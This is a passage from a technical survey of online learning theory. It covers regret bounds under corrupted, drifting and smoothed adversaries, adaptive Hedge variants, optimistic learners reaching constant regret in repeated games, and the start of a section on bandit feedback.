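Corruption also exposes the programming error of multiplying stored weights by exp(η_t u_t(i)) when the learning rate η_t falls over time. Suppose the adversary gives a wrong action a lead of 100 points in the first 100 rounds, after which the best action gains 0.1 per round. Hedge applies the current rate to the total payoffs, so the best action catches up after 1,000 more rounds. With stored weights, the early payoffs remain weighted by the higher early rates, and catching up takes about 10,500 more rounds. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of actions, the stored-weight version can have regret of order C/Δ, although it is nearly optimal without corruption.

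On curved sets, the algorithms that Tsuchiya and Ito study have regret of order log T when losses are random, and corruption adds a term of order √(C log T).

### Random functions from a drifting distribution

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, give the adversary more freedom. In their model, the stochastically extended adversary, the environment picks a new distribution over convex loss functions in every round and draws ℓ_t from it. Let F_t be the mean of that distribution. Two totals describe the environment:

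- the total variance S, the sum over rounds of the largest value over x of E‖∇ℓ_t(x) − ∇F_t(x)‖²;
- the total drift W, the sum over rounds of the largest value over x of ‖∇F_t(x) − ∇F_{t−1}(x)‖².

If the learner's set has diameter 1 and the mean functions are smooth, expected regret is at most

6√S + 4.3√W

plus a constant. The algorithm is optimistic FTRL with the previous gradient as its forecast. The forecast error has four parts: the noise in the current gradient, the noise in the previous one, the drift of the mean, and the change in the mean gradient caused by the learner's own movement. The credit for movement cancels the last part, as it did in the bound for smooth losses. The squares of the other three add up to order S + W, and regret is of the order of the square root of that sum.

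In the purely random case, the distribution never changes, so W is at most a constant, and S = vT if each gradient has variance v. Regret is then of order √(vT). In the purely adversarial case, each distribution puts all its weight on one function, so S is zero. W is at most 4G²T for gradients of length at most G, and the bound is the usual G√T. As an intermediate case, suppose G = 1, v = 0.01, and the distribution changes abruptly 25 times in 10,000 rounds. Then S is 100 and W is at most about 100, so √S + √W is at most about 20, while √T is 100. Sachs and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every combination of variance and drift.

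The gradient-variation bounds don't give this result directly, because they take the maximum over x for each function actually drawn, while S takes it after averaging over the draw. Wang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model*, point out that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Only the mean functions need to be smooth, so individual losses may have kinks.

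The bound does not improve when there is a gap between the actions' mean payoffs, so on independent linear payoffs it still grows like √T, even where Hedge would have bounded regret. If the mean functions are H-strongly convex, regret falls to order (log T)/H times the sum of the largest single-round variance and the largest single-round squared drift.

In the special case of corruption, the adversary adds its own functions to independent random ones, and the lengths of the added functions' gradients total at most C. The squared drift in a round is at most 2G times the drift, so W is at most about 4GC, and regret is at most of order √(vT) + √(GC). This bound answered Ito's question of whether a square-root dependence on C was possible for general convex losses.

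The model also covers an adversary that chooses all T functions in advance but cannot control their order, which is random. The draws are not independent, since the first T − 1 functions determine the last. But removing one of n remaining functions changes their mean gradient by at most 2G/(n − 1), and the squares of these changes add up to less than 7G² over all rounds. The changes therefore add only a constant to the regret, which is almost the same as for independent draws from the same functions.

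### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

Hedge's regret bound grows only like √(ln N) in the number N of competitors, but some natural classes of competitors are infinite. Suppose that in each round the learner sees an input between 0 and 1, predicts its label, and then sees the true label. It competes with all threshold rules, each of which predicts 1 for inputs above some cut-off and 0 below it.

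An unrestricted adversary can use binary search. It first presents the input 1/2 and picks the label with a fair coin. The cut-offs on one side of 1/2 all agree with that label, so the adversary presents the midpoint of that side next and repeats the process. After T rounds, some cut-off labels every input correctly, while the learner is right half the time on average, so the expected regret is T/2.

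A smoothed adversary must draw each input from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution, here the uniform one. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent and uniform, and lowering σ gives the adversary more control. The idea comes from Spielman and Teng, who used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

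The input now falls in any given interval of length w with probability at most w/σ, so binary search stops working once the remaining interval is shorter than σ. The learner can run Hedge on a grid of T/σ cut-offs. Any other cut-off agrees with a neighbouring grid point except on inputs in one cell of length σ/T, and each input lands in a given cell with probability at most 1/T. For σ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the grid has a million cut-offs and Hedge's regret bound is 263. The fullest cell contains fewer than ten inputs on average, so regret is at most about 272, compared with 5,000 under binary search.

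*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) extends this to every class with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For threshold rules, d = 1. Regret is of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), apart from lower-order terms and logarithmic factors.

The proof is difficult because an adaptive adversary can choose each distribution in response to earlier inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues replace the adversary's inputs with independent ones. In each round, they draw k uniform points and accept each point z with probability σp(z), where p is the adversary's chosen density. An accepted point has exactly the adversary's distribution, and the chance that no point is accepted is (1 − σ)^k. With k = (2 ln T)/σ, the adversary's T inputs are very likely all among the kT independent uniform points. If few of those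 points fall in any small region where two classifiers disagree, then few of the adversary's inputs do either.

Smoothing makes infinite classes learnable, but regret of order √T remains because smoothing restricts only the inputs, and the adversary can still choose any labels. The threshold class contains the rules "always 0" and "always 1". If a fair coin decides each label, competing with these two rules is the same as the original game with two actions, even when σ = 1. When σ is smaller, the adversary can carry out about log₂(1/σ) steps of binary search. By dividing the rounds equally among these steps and choosing labels by coin toss, it can force regret of order √(T log(1/σ)), as the block adversary did with N actions.

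The grid requires the learner to know the base distribution. Otherwise, the adversary can hide a long binary search in that distribution. Suppose σ = 0.01, T = 10,000, and the base distribution puts half its weight on one input with a known label and spreads the rest evenly over 700 points along a search path. The density limit then lets the adversary play a chosen point with probability 0.07 per round. The adversary tries each point in turn for 14 rounds, playing the known input whenever that point isn't drawn. It reaches about 460 of the points, and each first visit surprises the learner, even though some threshold rule gets every label right. In general, the number of surprises is of order √(T/σ).

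A surprise costs a constant amount even under a curved loss, so curvature doesn't rescue the learner. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) proves that regret of order √(T/σ) is unavoidable for some classes when the learner assigns probabilities to labels, although a learner who knows the base distribution can achieve order d up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, find a sharp transition for linear prediction under squared loss. Minimax regret is logarithmic in T if d = 1 or the inputs are independent draws, and of order √T in all other cases. (The d log T bound of the online Newton step assumes bounded coefficients and inputs.)

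Learning can be computationally tractable even when the base distribution is unknown. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that gives past inputs new random weights in every round and predicts with the classifier that does best on the perturbed data. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ) up to logarithmic factors, which is √d times the optimal regret. The algorithm solves one ordinary fitting problem per round and doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or T.

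*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) replaces the density limit with an arbitrary set of permitted distributions and characterizes the sets that allow learning. For some function classes, including linear classifiers, a learner can succeed without knowing which of the learnable sets the adversary is using.

### A benchmark that changes over time

When payoffs drift, the best fixed action may be a poor benchmark. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2015) compared the learner with the action that has the highest mean payoff in each round. They assumed that the largest change in any action's mean from one round to the next, summed over all rounds, is at most V. V differs from the variation V_T, which sums squared changes in the payoffs themselves and is used with a fixed benchmark.

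A learner that knows V can restart Hedge every B rounds. If the means change by V_b within a block, the action that was best at the start is never more than 2V_b below the current best. Over all blocks this costs at most 2BV, and Hedge's regret adds √((B/2) ln N) per block, so the total shortfall is at most

T√((ln N)/(2B)) + 2BV.

The best number of rounds between restarts, B, is of order (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3) for a fixed number of actions. For two actions, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the learner should restart about every 129 rounds, and the bound on its shortfall is 776. Hedge's bound on regret against a fixed action over the same number of rounds is 59.

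No algorithm achieves a better order than T^(2/3)V^(1/3). The adversary can repeat Dekel and Menon's construction in every block of B rounds, with a new hidden coin toss and a difference of 1/√B between the two means. The learner then loses order √B per block and T/√B in total. The means change by at most 1/√B at each new block, so V is about T/B^(3/2). Solving for B and substituting into T/√B gives T^(2/3)V^(1/3). A benchmark that plays one fixed action would gain little against this adversary, because that action is the worse one in about half the blocks.

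The slow wave from the discussion of predictable payoffs shows how much the two measures of variation differ. Its V_T is 4.9, but its V is 200, because action A's payoff rises and falls by a full point in each of 100 cycles. Playing the best action in every round earns about 1,590 more in total than playing either action throughout. Because the payoffs have no noise, a learner can come close to this changing benchmark by playing the previous round's best action, which falls at most about 6 short. The rate T^(2/3)V^(1/3) applies when noise hides the drift.

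*Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) uses a changing benchmark for the stochastically extended adversary. One application is species monitoring, where the proportions of the species change over time but don't depend on the learner's classifications.

### One algorithm for an unknown environment

We rarely know in advance which of these environments a learner will face. Ideally, its algorithm would keep the √T guarantee and still have low regret when the payoffs are easy. Hedge with the falling rate does this for independent payoffs with a gap, but its rate depends only on t, so it doesn't exploit other kinds of regularity.

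AdaHedge, from *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, derives its rate from the payoffs. Let

δ_t = (1/η_t) ln( Σ_i x_t(i) exp(η_t u_t(i)) ) − ⟨u_t, x_t⟩.

In the analysis of the falling rate, Hoeffding's lemma replaced this quantity by its upper limit, η_t/8. AdaHedge computes it, keeps the running total D_t = δ_1 + … + δ_t, and sets η_t = (ln N)/D_{t−1}. The earlier proof then gives

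R_T ≤ (ln N)/η_T + D_T ≤ 2D_T.

The worst-case bound follows from D_t² − D_{t−1}² = 2δ_t D_{t−1} + δ_t² ≤ (ln N)/4 + δ_t². Summing over t gives regret of at most √(T ln N) + 2, almost the same as for the falling rate.

On easy payoffs D_t soon stops growing, so the rate stops falling. If one of two actions has payoff 1 and the other 0 in every round, AdaHedge's regret is 0.84. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant doesn't change AdaHedge's choices, so if one action's payoff is always exactly 0.1 higher than the other's, its regret is only 0.08, compared with about 6 for the falling rate. AdaHedge's weakness is that its rate never rises, so difficult early rounds keep the rate low for the rest of the game. The same paper presents a second algorithm, which alternates between follow the leader and AdaHedge. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of the smaller of follow the leader's regret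 and AdaHedge's bound, plus a constant.

A learner can also combine a safe algorithm A with a bold one B, such as follow the leader. Running ordinary Hedge on the two would add regret of order √T against both, which would cancel B's advantage on easy payoffs. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014) avoid this in (A,B)-Prod by giving B a fixed weight of 1 − η and A a starting weight of only η. After each round, the learner multiplies A's weight by 1 + ηd_t, where d_t is A's payoff minus B's. The learner follows each algorithm in proportion to its weight.

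If s_t is A's share of the total weight, the learner earns s_t d_t more than B in round t, and the total weight grows by the factor 1 + ηs_t d_t. Since ln(1 + y) ≤ y, the logarithm of the final total weight is at most η times the learner's lead over B. The total is also at least B's weight, 1 − η, so for η ≤ 1/2 the learner never falls more than

−ln(1 − η)/η ≤ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4

behind B, however long the game. Comparing the total with A's weight instead shows that the learner falls at most (ln(1/η))/η + ηT behind A. The best η makes this of order √(T ln T).

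The worst-case guarantee is therefore much weaker. Over 10,000 rounds with two actions, the learner may fall 394 behind A, on top of A's own regret bound of 59. The learner must also choose B in advance and gains only on payoffs that suit B. Ito reports that Huang and colleagues used this technique to protect the follow-the-leader algorithm on curved sets.

Squint, which Koolen and van Erven introduced in 2015, tries many learning rates at once. Let R(i) be the learner's regret so far against action i, and V(i) the sum of the squares of its per-round terms. For a list of rates η = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a simple version of Squint plays action i with probability proportional to

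Σ_η η·exp(ηR(i) − η²V(i)).

With these probabilities, the average of exp(ηR(i) − η²V(i)) over all actions and rates never rises above its starting value of 1. This follows from exp(y − y²) ≤ 1 + y for y ≥ −1/2, since the linear terms cancel. With K rates on the list, every action and every rate therefore satisfy

R(i) ≤ (ln N + ln K)/η + ηV(i),

and the bound holds for the best rate on the list without the learner having to find it. Regret is thus of order √(V(i)(ln N + ln K)), plus a term of order ln N + ln K. About log T rates suffice, so the price of not knowing the right one is the extra ln ln T, which is only about 2 for 10,000 rounds. For the best action, V(i) is at most the sum of the probabilities that the learner puts on wrong actions. Ito's argument about corruption therefore applies to Squint too, with the extra ln ln T.

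For convex losses, the learner may not know the curvature either. *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) left open whether a single algorithm could handle convex, exp-concave and strongly convex losses under the stochastically extended adversary. The universal method of Zhao and colleagues handles all three, with regret of order √S + √W in the convex case. The basic version evaluates a separate gradient for each of its roughly log T component learners, while a refined version needs only one gradient per round. If T is unknown, the algorithm adds component learners during play, because restarting would add logarithmic factors and spoil the fast rates.

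These methods still assume that the learner knows the size of the set. The algorithms of Wang and colleagues don't require this, and their regret depends on the distance r between the origin and the benchmark point. If the learner knows a limit on the gradients, regret is of order r² + r(√S + √W), up to logarithmic factors. If it doesn't, the main term grows from r(√S + √W) to r²(√S + √W), which is ten times larger for a benchmark at distance 10, and there are further terms that include r⁴.

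## Payoffs produced by other learners in a repeated game

When a learner's payoffs come from a game whose other players are also learning, Hedge's worst-case guarantee still applies, so regret is at most of order √T. But if all players run stable algorithms, their mixed strategies change only a little from one round to the next. Each player's payoffs depend on the others' strategies, so the previous payoff vector is a good forecast of the next one. With a suitable optimistic algorithm, each player's regret then stays below a constant however long they play. Researchers have known this for two-player zero-sum games since the 2010s, and two teams proved it for every finite game in August and September 2026.

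### Payoffs in self-play

The game has n players with N actions each, and in each round t all players pick mixed strategies at the same time. Player i's payoff vector u_{i,t} lists the expected payoff of each of its actions when the other players draw from their current mixed strategies. The player sees this whole vector after the round and needs no information about the others' payoffs. In self-play, all players follow the same learning rule.

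Syrgkanis and colleagues show that optimistic Hedge with learning rate η moves a player's strategy by at most 2η per round, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A player's payoffs change by at most the total distance the other players' strategies move. With three players and η = 0.01, no payoff changes by more than 0.04 per round, while an adversary could change it by 1.

### From low regret to equilibrium

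Low regret for all players also tells us something about the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be the matrix of the row player's payoffs, with entries in [0,1], and let the column player receive 1 minus the row player's payoff. The row player's strategies are x_t and the column player's are y_t, with averages x̄ and ȳ. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

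R_x + R_y = T · ( max over x of ⟨x, Aȳ⟩ − min over y of ⟨x̄, Ay⟩ ).

The maximum is at least ⟨x̄, Aȳ⟩ and the minimum is at most the same value, so the sum of regrets is never negative. If the sum is at most εT, neither player could gain more than ε by changing from its average strategy while the other keeps to its own. The average strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, a result Freund and Schapire published in 1999. The error shrinks like 1/√T when regret is of order √T, and like 1/T when regret is constant.

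These results concern averages, but in some zero-sum games the players' current strategies approach equilibrium very slowly. Farina cites a theorem that, for optimistic FTRL with the usual penalties, no bound on the current strategies' error can shrink to zero as T grows if it depends only on T and the numbers of actions.

In games with more than two players, or where the players' interests are not opposed, computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable. Low regret leads to a weaker solution called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws one action for each player from a joint distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by ignoring the mediator and playing one fixed action while the others comply.

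For example, a traffic light at a crossing shows green to one of two drivers, chosen with equal probability, and red to the other. A driver gets 1 for going alone, 1/2 for stopping and 0 for a crash. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who also obeys it gets 3/4 on average, while one who always goes or always stops gets only 1/2.

To get such a distribution from T rounds of play, the mediator picks one of the rounds at random and draws each player's action from its strategy in that round. A player's gain from always playing action a is its average regret against a. The largest possible gain is therefore the largest regret of any player divided by T, as Ha (2026) states in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. Every player's regret must therefore be small, whereas in zero-sum games a bound on the sum of regrets is enough.

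### Two optimistic learners in a zero-sum game

Suppose the row player has N actions, the column player has M, and both use optimistic Hedge with the previous payoff vector as the forecast. Let P_x be the sum of the squared distances between the row player's successive strategies, and let P_y be the same sum for the column player.

The row player's payoff vector is Ay_t, so its forecast error is A(y_t − y_{t−1}). Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of A leaves this vector unchanged, because the entries of y_t − y_{t−1} sum to zero. No entry of the error therefore exceeds half the distance that the opponent moved. In round 1 both players forecast 1/2 for every action and are wrong by at most 1/2. The bound for optimistic FTRL, including its negative term for movement, becomes

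R_x ≤ (ln N)/η + η/4 + (η/4)P_y − P_x/(8η),

R_y ≤ (ln M)/η + η/4 + (η/4)P_x − P_y/(8η).

Each player's movement raises the opponent's bound and lowers its own. With η = 1/2 the reduction is twice the increase, and adding the two lines gives

R_x + R_y ≤ 2(ln N + ln M) + 1/4 − (P_x + P_y)/8.

The left-hand side is never negative, so P_x + P_y is at most 16(ln N + ln M) + 2. The players' total squared movement is therefore finite even in an endless game. Substituting this limit for P_y in the first line yields

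R_x ≤ 4 ln N + 2 ln M + 3/8

for every T, and the column player has the same bound with N and M exchanged. With two actions each, neither regret ever exceeds 4.6. Hedge's worst-case bound for 10,000 rounds is 58.9.

Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, examines how tight a bound this argument can give. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the sum of the two regrets is at most 2(ln N + ln M) + 1. Tsuchiya also constructs a zero-sum game in which, as T grows, the players' regrets reach (ln N)/η and (ln M)/η′, where η and η′ are their learning rates. The leading term of the bound is therefore tight for optimistic Hedge with the rates used to prove it. Players who know each other's number of actions can choose better rates and reduce the sum to order √(ln N · ln M). If one player has a million actions and the other two, the bound falls from 30 to 14.4.

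Plain Hedge has no such guarantee. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that for every fixed learning rate there is a zero-sum game in which Hedge has regret of order √T against an opponent that best-responds to x_t in each round. Two games show why. In matching pennies, the row player receives 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. The opponent's best response always rewards the side that the row player is less likely to choose. This produces the alternating payoffs from the analysis of Hedge's bound, on which Hedge loses about η/8 per round, or ηT/8 in total. In the other game, one action always has payoff 1 and the other 0, and Hedge loses about (ln 2)/η before it settles on the better action. The product of the two total losses is about T(ln 2)/8 for any η, so at least one of them is about 0.29√T or more.

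Chen and Peng showed in 2020 that when two players both use plain Hedge with the same fixed learning rate, one of them can still have regret of order √T, even in a game with two actions per player.

### Negative regret in general games

With n players, a forecast error is at most the total distance that the other n − 1 players moved. Syrgkanis and colleagues show that the movement terms still cancel in the sum if η = 1/(2(n − 1)), so the sum of all regrets is at most 2n(n − 1) ln N for any T. The next step fails, however, because the sum of regrets can be negative outside zero-sum games.

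Suppose that player 1 receives 1 when both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Player 2 receives 1 for action A and 0 for action B, whatever player 1 does. If the players alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), player 1 earns T, while either fixed action would have earned T/2. Player 2 earns T/2 but could have earned T by always playing A. Their regrets are −T/2 and T/2, which sum to zero. A bound on the sum of regrets therefore doesn't rule out this sequence of play, although optimistic learners wouldn't produce it, since player 2 would soon settle on A.

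The sum of the players' regrets is still useful for studying their total payoff. In smooth games, a class that includes some auctions, this sum limits how far the average total payoff can fall below a fixed fraction of the best possible total. If the sum stays bounded as T grows, this limit shrinks like 1/T.

Syrgkanis and colleagues also simulated an auction in which four bidders competed for four items, each bidder wanting only one. With η = 0.1, both the sum of regrets and the largest individual regret were much lower under optimistic Hedge than under plain Hedge. Bids followed a sawtooth pattern over time under plain Hedge and were much steadier under optimistic Hedge. The total value of the items won was about the same on average under both.

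To bound each player's regret separately, Syrgkanis and colleagues give up the cancellation and use only the fact that strategies move slowly. Every forecast error is at most 2η(n − 1), so

R_i ≤ (ln N)/η + 4η³(n − 1)²T.

Setting η = (n − 1)^(−1/2) · T^(−1/4) gives a regret of at most (ln N + 4)√(n − 1) · T^(1/4). For two players with two actions each, this bound is 47 over 10,000 rounds and 148 over a million, compared with worst-case bounds of 59 and 589.

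### Smoothness of higher order

Chen and Peng reduced the exponent to 1/6 for two players. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) then proved in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* that optimistic Hedge has regret of order n · log N · log⁴T in every game.

The analysis starts from a sharper regret bound for optimistic Hedge. The bound depends on two variances, both computed over actions drawn from the player's current strategy. It increases with the variance of the change in payoff since the last round, and decreases with the variance of the last round's payoff. Regret therefore stays low if the first variance, summed over the rounds, is at most about half the sum of the second. This condition holds when payoffs change slowly relative to how much they differ between actions.

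Small changes alone don't guarantee this, because the differences between actions may be just as small. Daskalakis and colleagues look at higher-order differences, meaning the changes in the changes and so on. If a payoff follows a sine wave that advances by a small angle ω per round, its first difference is about ω times the wave's amplitude, and its order-h difference is about ω^h times the amplitude. Tiny high-order differences therefore rule out fast waves of any notable amplitude.

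In self-play, each further difference introduces another factor of order nη, because strategies respond to payoffs at rate η and payoffs depend on the other players' strategies. At order log T the differences are negligible, and a Fourier argument then works back down to the first difference. The proof requires η of order 1/(n log⁴T), and the log⁴T in the regret bound comes from (ln N)/η. Leaving out constants and taking logarithms to base 2, as in the paper, log⁴T exceeds √T until T is about 10¹³, so the gain appears only in extremely long games.

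### Lifting

The proof for zero-sum games would work in general if no player's regret could be negative. In 2022 Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues found a way to ensure this, called lifting. Let g_t be the payoff vector in round t minus what the learner earned in that round, so the sum of g_t(a) over the rounds is the regret against action a. The learner chooses a point λx, where x is a mixed strategy and λ is a number between 0 and 1, and plays x.

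The learner's payoff in this lifted problem is always zero, because ⟨g_t, x_t⟩ = 0. The best fixed point in hindsight is either a single action, whose total payoff is the regret against that action, or the origin, whose total payoff is zero. Regret in the lifted problem is therefore the larger of R_T and zero. Because it is never negative, adding up the players' regret bounds limits their total movement in any game, provided that the forecast errors are small compared with that movement.

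Lifting also changes how fast a player learns. If a player is doing better than every fixed action, all entries of its summed g_t are negative, and the optimal λ is small. In the 2026 algorithms, the player then uses Hedge with a learning rate of order η√λ. A player that is far ahead therefore learns more slowly, which makes its behaviour easier for the others to predict.

The movement term measures how far λx moves, but when λ is small, x can change a lot while λx barely moves. Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues addressed this problem with a logarithmic penalty. This penalty is infinite at the boundary of the set, and its range over the points that matter grows like N log T, so their regret bound is of order nN log T. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina later reduced the dependence on N to log²N by controlling the learning rate directly, but the factor log T remained.

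### Constant regret in every finite game

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) prove regret bounds that no longer depend on T. The two teams worked independently, but both combined an entropy-based penalty of bounded range with lifting and better forecasts. Liu and colleagues developed the first versions of their proofs with help from ChatGPT, and Abbadi and colleagues used it for some design choices in their algorithm and analysis.

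If the forecast is the previous vector g_{t−1}, its error is the first difference of g. The linear extrapolation 2g_{t−1} − g_{t−2} has the second difference as its error. Forecasts that combine more past vectors can have a difference of any higher order as their error. Abbadi and colleagues use order n + 1, a choice related to the number of players.

A player's payoffs change because players change their strategies. Up to terms that the proof can control, player j's change of strategy is its latest g multiplied by a response factor of size at most about η√λ_j. Taking another difference brings in another player's change of strategy. If the product already contains a response factor for that player, the factor's √λ_j makes up for the movement term's weak control when λ_j is small. A term can therefore remain uncontrolled only if every further difference brings in a player that has not yet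 appeared, which is impossible once all n players have appeared.

High-order differences have a drawback of their own. If a sequence alternates between 1 and −1, each difference doubles its size, so with ten players a difference of order 11 multiplies it by 2,048. Both teams therefore discount the past. In the simplest case, of order one, the discounted forecast is

m_t = (1 − δ)g_{t−1} + δm_{t−1},

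which is an exponential moving average of past vectors. With δ = n/(n + 1), each order multiplies the alternating sequence by 2/(1 + δ) instead of 2. For ten players and order 11, the total factor is only 1.7. Liu and colleagues build their forecast from n such averages. The first tracks g, each later one tracks the error that the earlier ones leave, and the forecast is their sum.

For payoffs between −1 and 1, Abbadi and colleagues prove that every player's regret is at most

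45(n + 1)³(16 + 4 ln N + ln²N)

for all T. The bound of Liu and colleagues is of order n²¹ log⁴N, and they did not try to optimize the exponents. Abbadi and colleagues attribute their tighter guarantee to a more direct construction of the forecast and a simpler expansion of its error.

Both algorithms must solve a one-dimensional problem for λ in every round. Ha then showed that ordinary optimistic Hedge with a small enough constant learning rate also has constant regret in every game. The proof relies on an existence theorem from algebra, so it gives no value for the constant. Ha and Luo (2026) report in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that Dagan and colleagues found this constant can be exponential in nN with three or more players.

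Ha and Luo avoid the exponential growth by adjusting the learning rate. Their rate in the next round is

η_{t+1} = 1/√(β² + (S_t/Λ)²), with β = 128√n and Λ = 16(1 + ln N).

S_t is the player's "soft" regret, which compares its total payoff with that of the best fixed mixed strategy after subtracting an entropy penalty. The player lowers its learning rate when S_t is far from zero, especially when its payoff is far ahead of the benchmark. Hedge always leaves some probability on bad actions. If the formula used ordinary regret, the resulting losses would raise regret and lower the learning rate, which would keep the probability on those actions. Ha and Luo prove that this loop can produce linear regret.

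With soft regret, every player's regret is at most 5,120√n · ln N. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) had given a bound of the same order shortly before, using a different algorithm.

| Year | Source | Order of each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Syrgkanis and colleagues | √n · log N · T^(1/4) |
| 2020 | Chen and Peng (two players) | (log N)^(5/6) · T^(1/6) |
| 2021 | Daskalakis and colleagues | n · log N · log⁴T |
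| 2022 | Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues | nN · log T |
| 2025 | Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina | n · log²N · log T |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | n²¹ · log⁴N |
| 2026 | Abbadi and colleagues | n³ · log²N |
| 2026 | Ha and Luo | √n · log N |

The proven constant bounds are still far too large to be useful in practice. For two players with two actions each and payoffs in [0,1], the bound is about 2 × 10⁴¹ for Liu and colleagues, 11,700 for Abbadi and colleagues, and 5,020 for Ha and Luo. Even Ha and Luo's bound is higher than the 2015 T^(1/4) bound until about 1.3 trillion rounds. Actual regret may be much lower, since the proofs use loose estimates at every step.

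### A lower bound for all deterministic rules

*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) proves that no deterministic algorithm can make the constant independent of the number of actions. If both players have N actions and T is at least of order log N, then for every pair of deterministic learning rules there is a zero-sum game in which at least one player's regret is of order log N. This holds even if each player also sees the opponent's past strategies and payoffs. Optimistic Hedge counts as deterministic because it computes its mixed strategies from the payoff vectors without random draws.

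The proof builds the payoff matrix while the two algorithms run. It starts with a matrix of zeros and a vector r_0 of ones. After the players choose x_t and y_t, the adversary picks a vector r_t, with one entry per row, and a vector c_t, with one entry per column. All entries lie between −1 and 1. The vector r_t must be orthogonal to x_1, …, x_t, and c_t must be orthogonal to y_1, …, y_t. The adversary then adds

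(1/3)(r_t − r_{t−1})c_tᵀ

to the matrix and shows the players their payoffs under the result.

Because of the orthogonality, later additions don't change the payoffs that the players have already seen. Deterministic players would therefore have made the same choices with the final matrix from the start, so the adversary can fix that matrix in advance.

Suppose that one entry of r_t and one entry of c_t stay at 1 for all k rounds of the construction. The row with the constant entry contains only zeros, so playing it always yields 0. The column with the constant entry ends up as (r_k − 1)/3. Each x_t is orthogonal to r_k, so against that column the row player would have received −1/3 in every round. Comparing the players with this fixed row and column shows that their regrets sum to at least k/3.

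The construction can't go on for long. If x_t is uniform, for example, orthogonality allows at most half of the entries of r_t to be 1. An entry that drops below 1 becomes 0 in the next round and stays there, which keeps the payoffs between −1 and 1. About half of the remaining 1s disappear in each round, so k is at most about log₂N. The proof requires k · 2^k + 1 actions per player. With 10,241 actions, k is 10 and the sum of regrets is at least 3.3, while the upper bound for optimistic Hedge is 38.

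When the players have different numbers of actions, N and M, Tsuchiya proves a lower bound of order √(log N · log M) over a wide range of N and M. This matches the upper bound for players who know each other's number of actions. The range has to exclude very small games because, if one player has only two actions, some deterministic rules keep both players' regrets at or below 4, however many actions the other player has.

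### Full payoff vectors and players who deviate

Constant regret requires each player to see the expected payoff of every action against the others' mixed strategies. If the players saw only the payoffs against the actions the others drew, those payoffs would again be random. In matching pennies, an opponent who mixes evenly would generate the same payoffs as the fair coin in the lower bound, and any learner's regret on them would be of order √T.

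The other condition is that all players follow the algorithm, because a single player who departs from it can make the others' payoffs unpredictable. Abbadi and colleagues restore the √T guarantee by having each player follow the algorithm until its own regret exceeds the bound that holds if everyone follows it. The player then switches permanently to an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee, such as Hedge with a falling learning rate.

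If everyone follows the rule, nobody ever switches, because all players run the original algorithm until someone switches, and that keeps every player's regret at or below B. If some players deviate, the regret of a player who follows the rule is at most B, plus the regret added in the round that triggers the switch, plus Hedge's regret from then on. For the zero-sum game with two actions each, B is less than 4.6 and one round adds at most 1. Over 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 89 against any opponent, compared with 83.3 for using Hedge with the falling rate throughout.

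The switch is permanent, so even a temporary deviation by an opponent can end the constant guarantee. Some algorithms adjust more gradually. The algorithm of Syrgkanis and colleagues restarts with a lower learning rate as the total squared change in payoffs grows. Its regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order T^(1/4) in self-play and √T against any opponent. Ha and Luo's algorithm never switches or restarts, and its regret is of order √(T log N) against any opponent.

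For zero-sum games, *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* presents a version of optimistic Hedge that sets its learning rate from observed changes in payoffs, including the opponent's. Its regret is of order log N times the range of the payoffs, and the players don't need to know that range in advance. If the opponent deviates from the rule, the added regret grows only as the square root of the total deviation.

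## What changes when the learner sees only its own payoff

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler never finds out what the other machines would have paid. A website that shows each visitor one advertisement and a doctor who gives each patient one treatment face the same problem. Minimax regret rises from order √(T ln N) to order √(NT), and a clear gap between the actions no longer keeps regret bounded.

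### Too many actions to sample

Suppose the adversary picks one of the N actions at random and gives it a payoff of 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 in each round, while each other action has a payoff of 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2. The learner needs about 1/ε² plays of each action to tell a better one from a worse one, or N/ε² rounds in total. If ε is about √(N/T), the game ends before the learner has identified the better action, and losing ε per round for T rounds gives regret of order √(NT).

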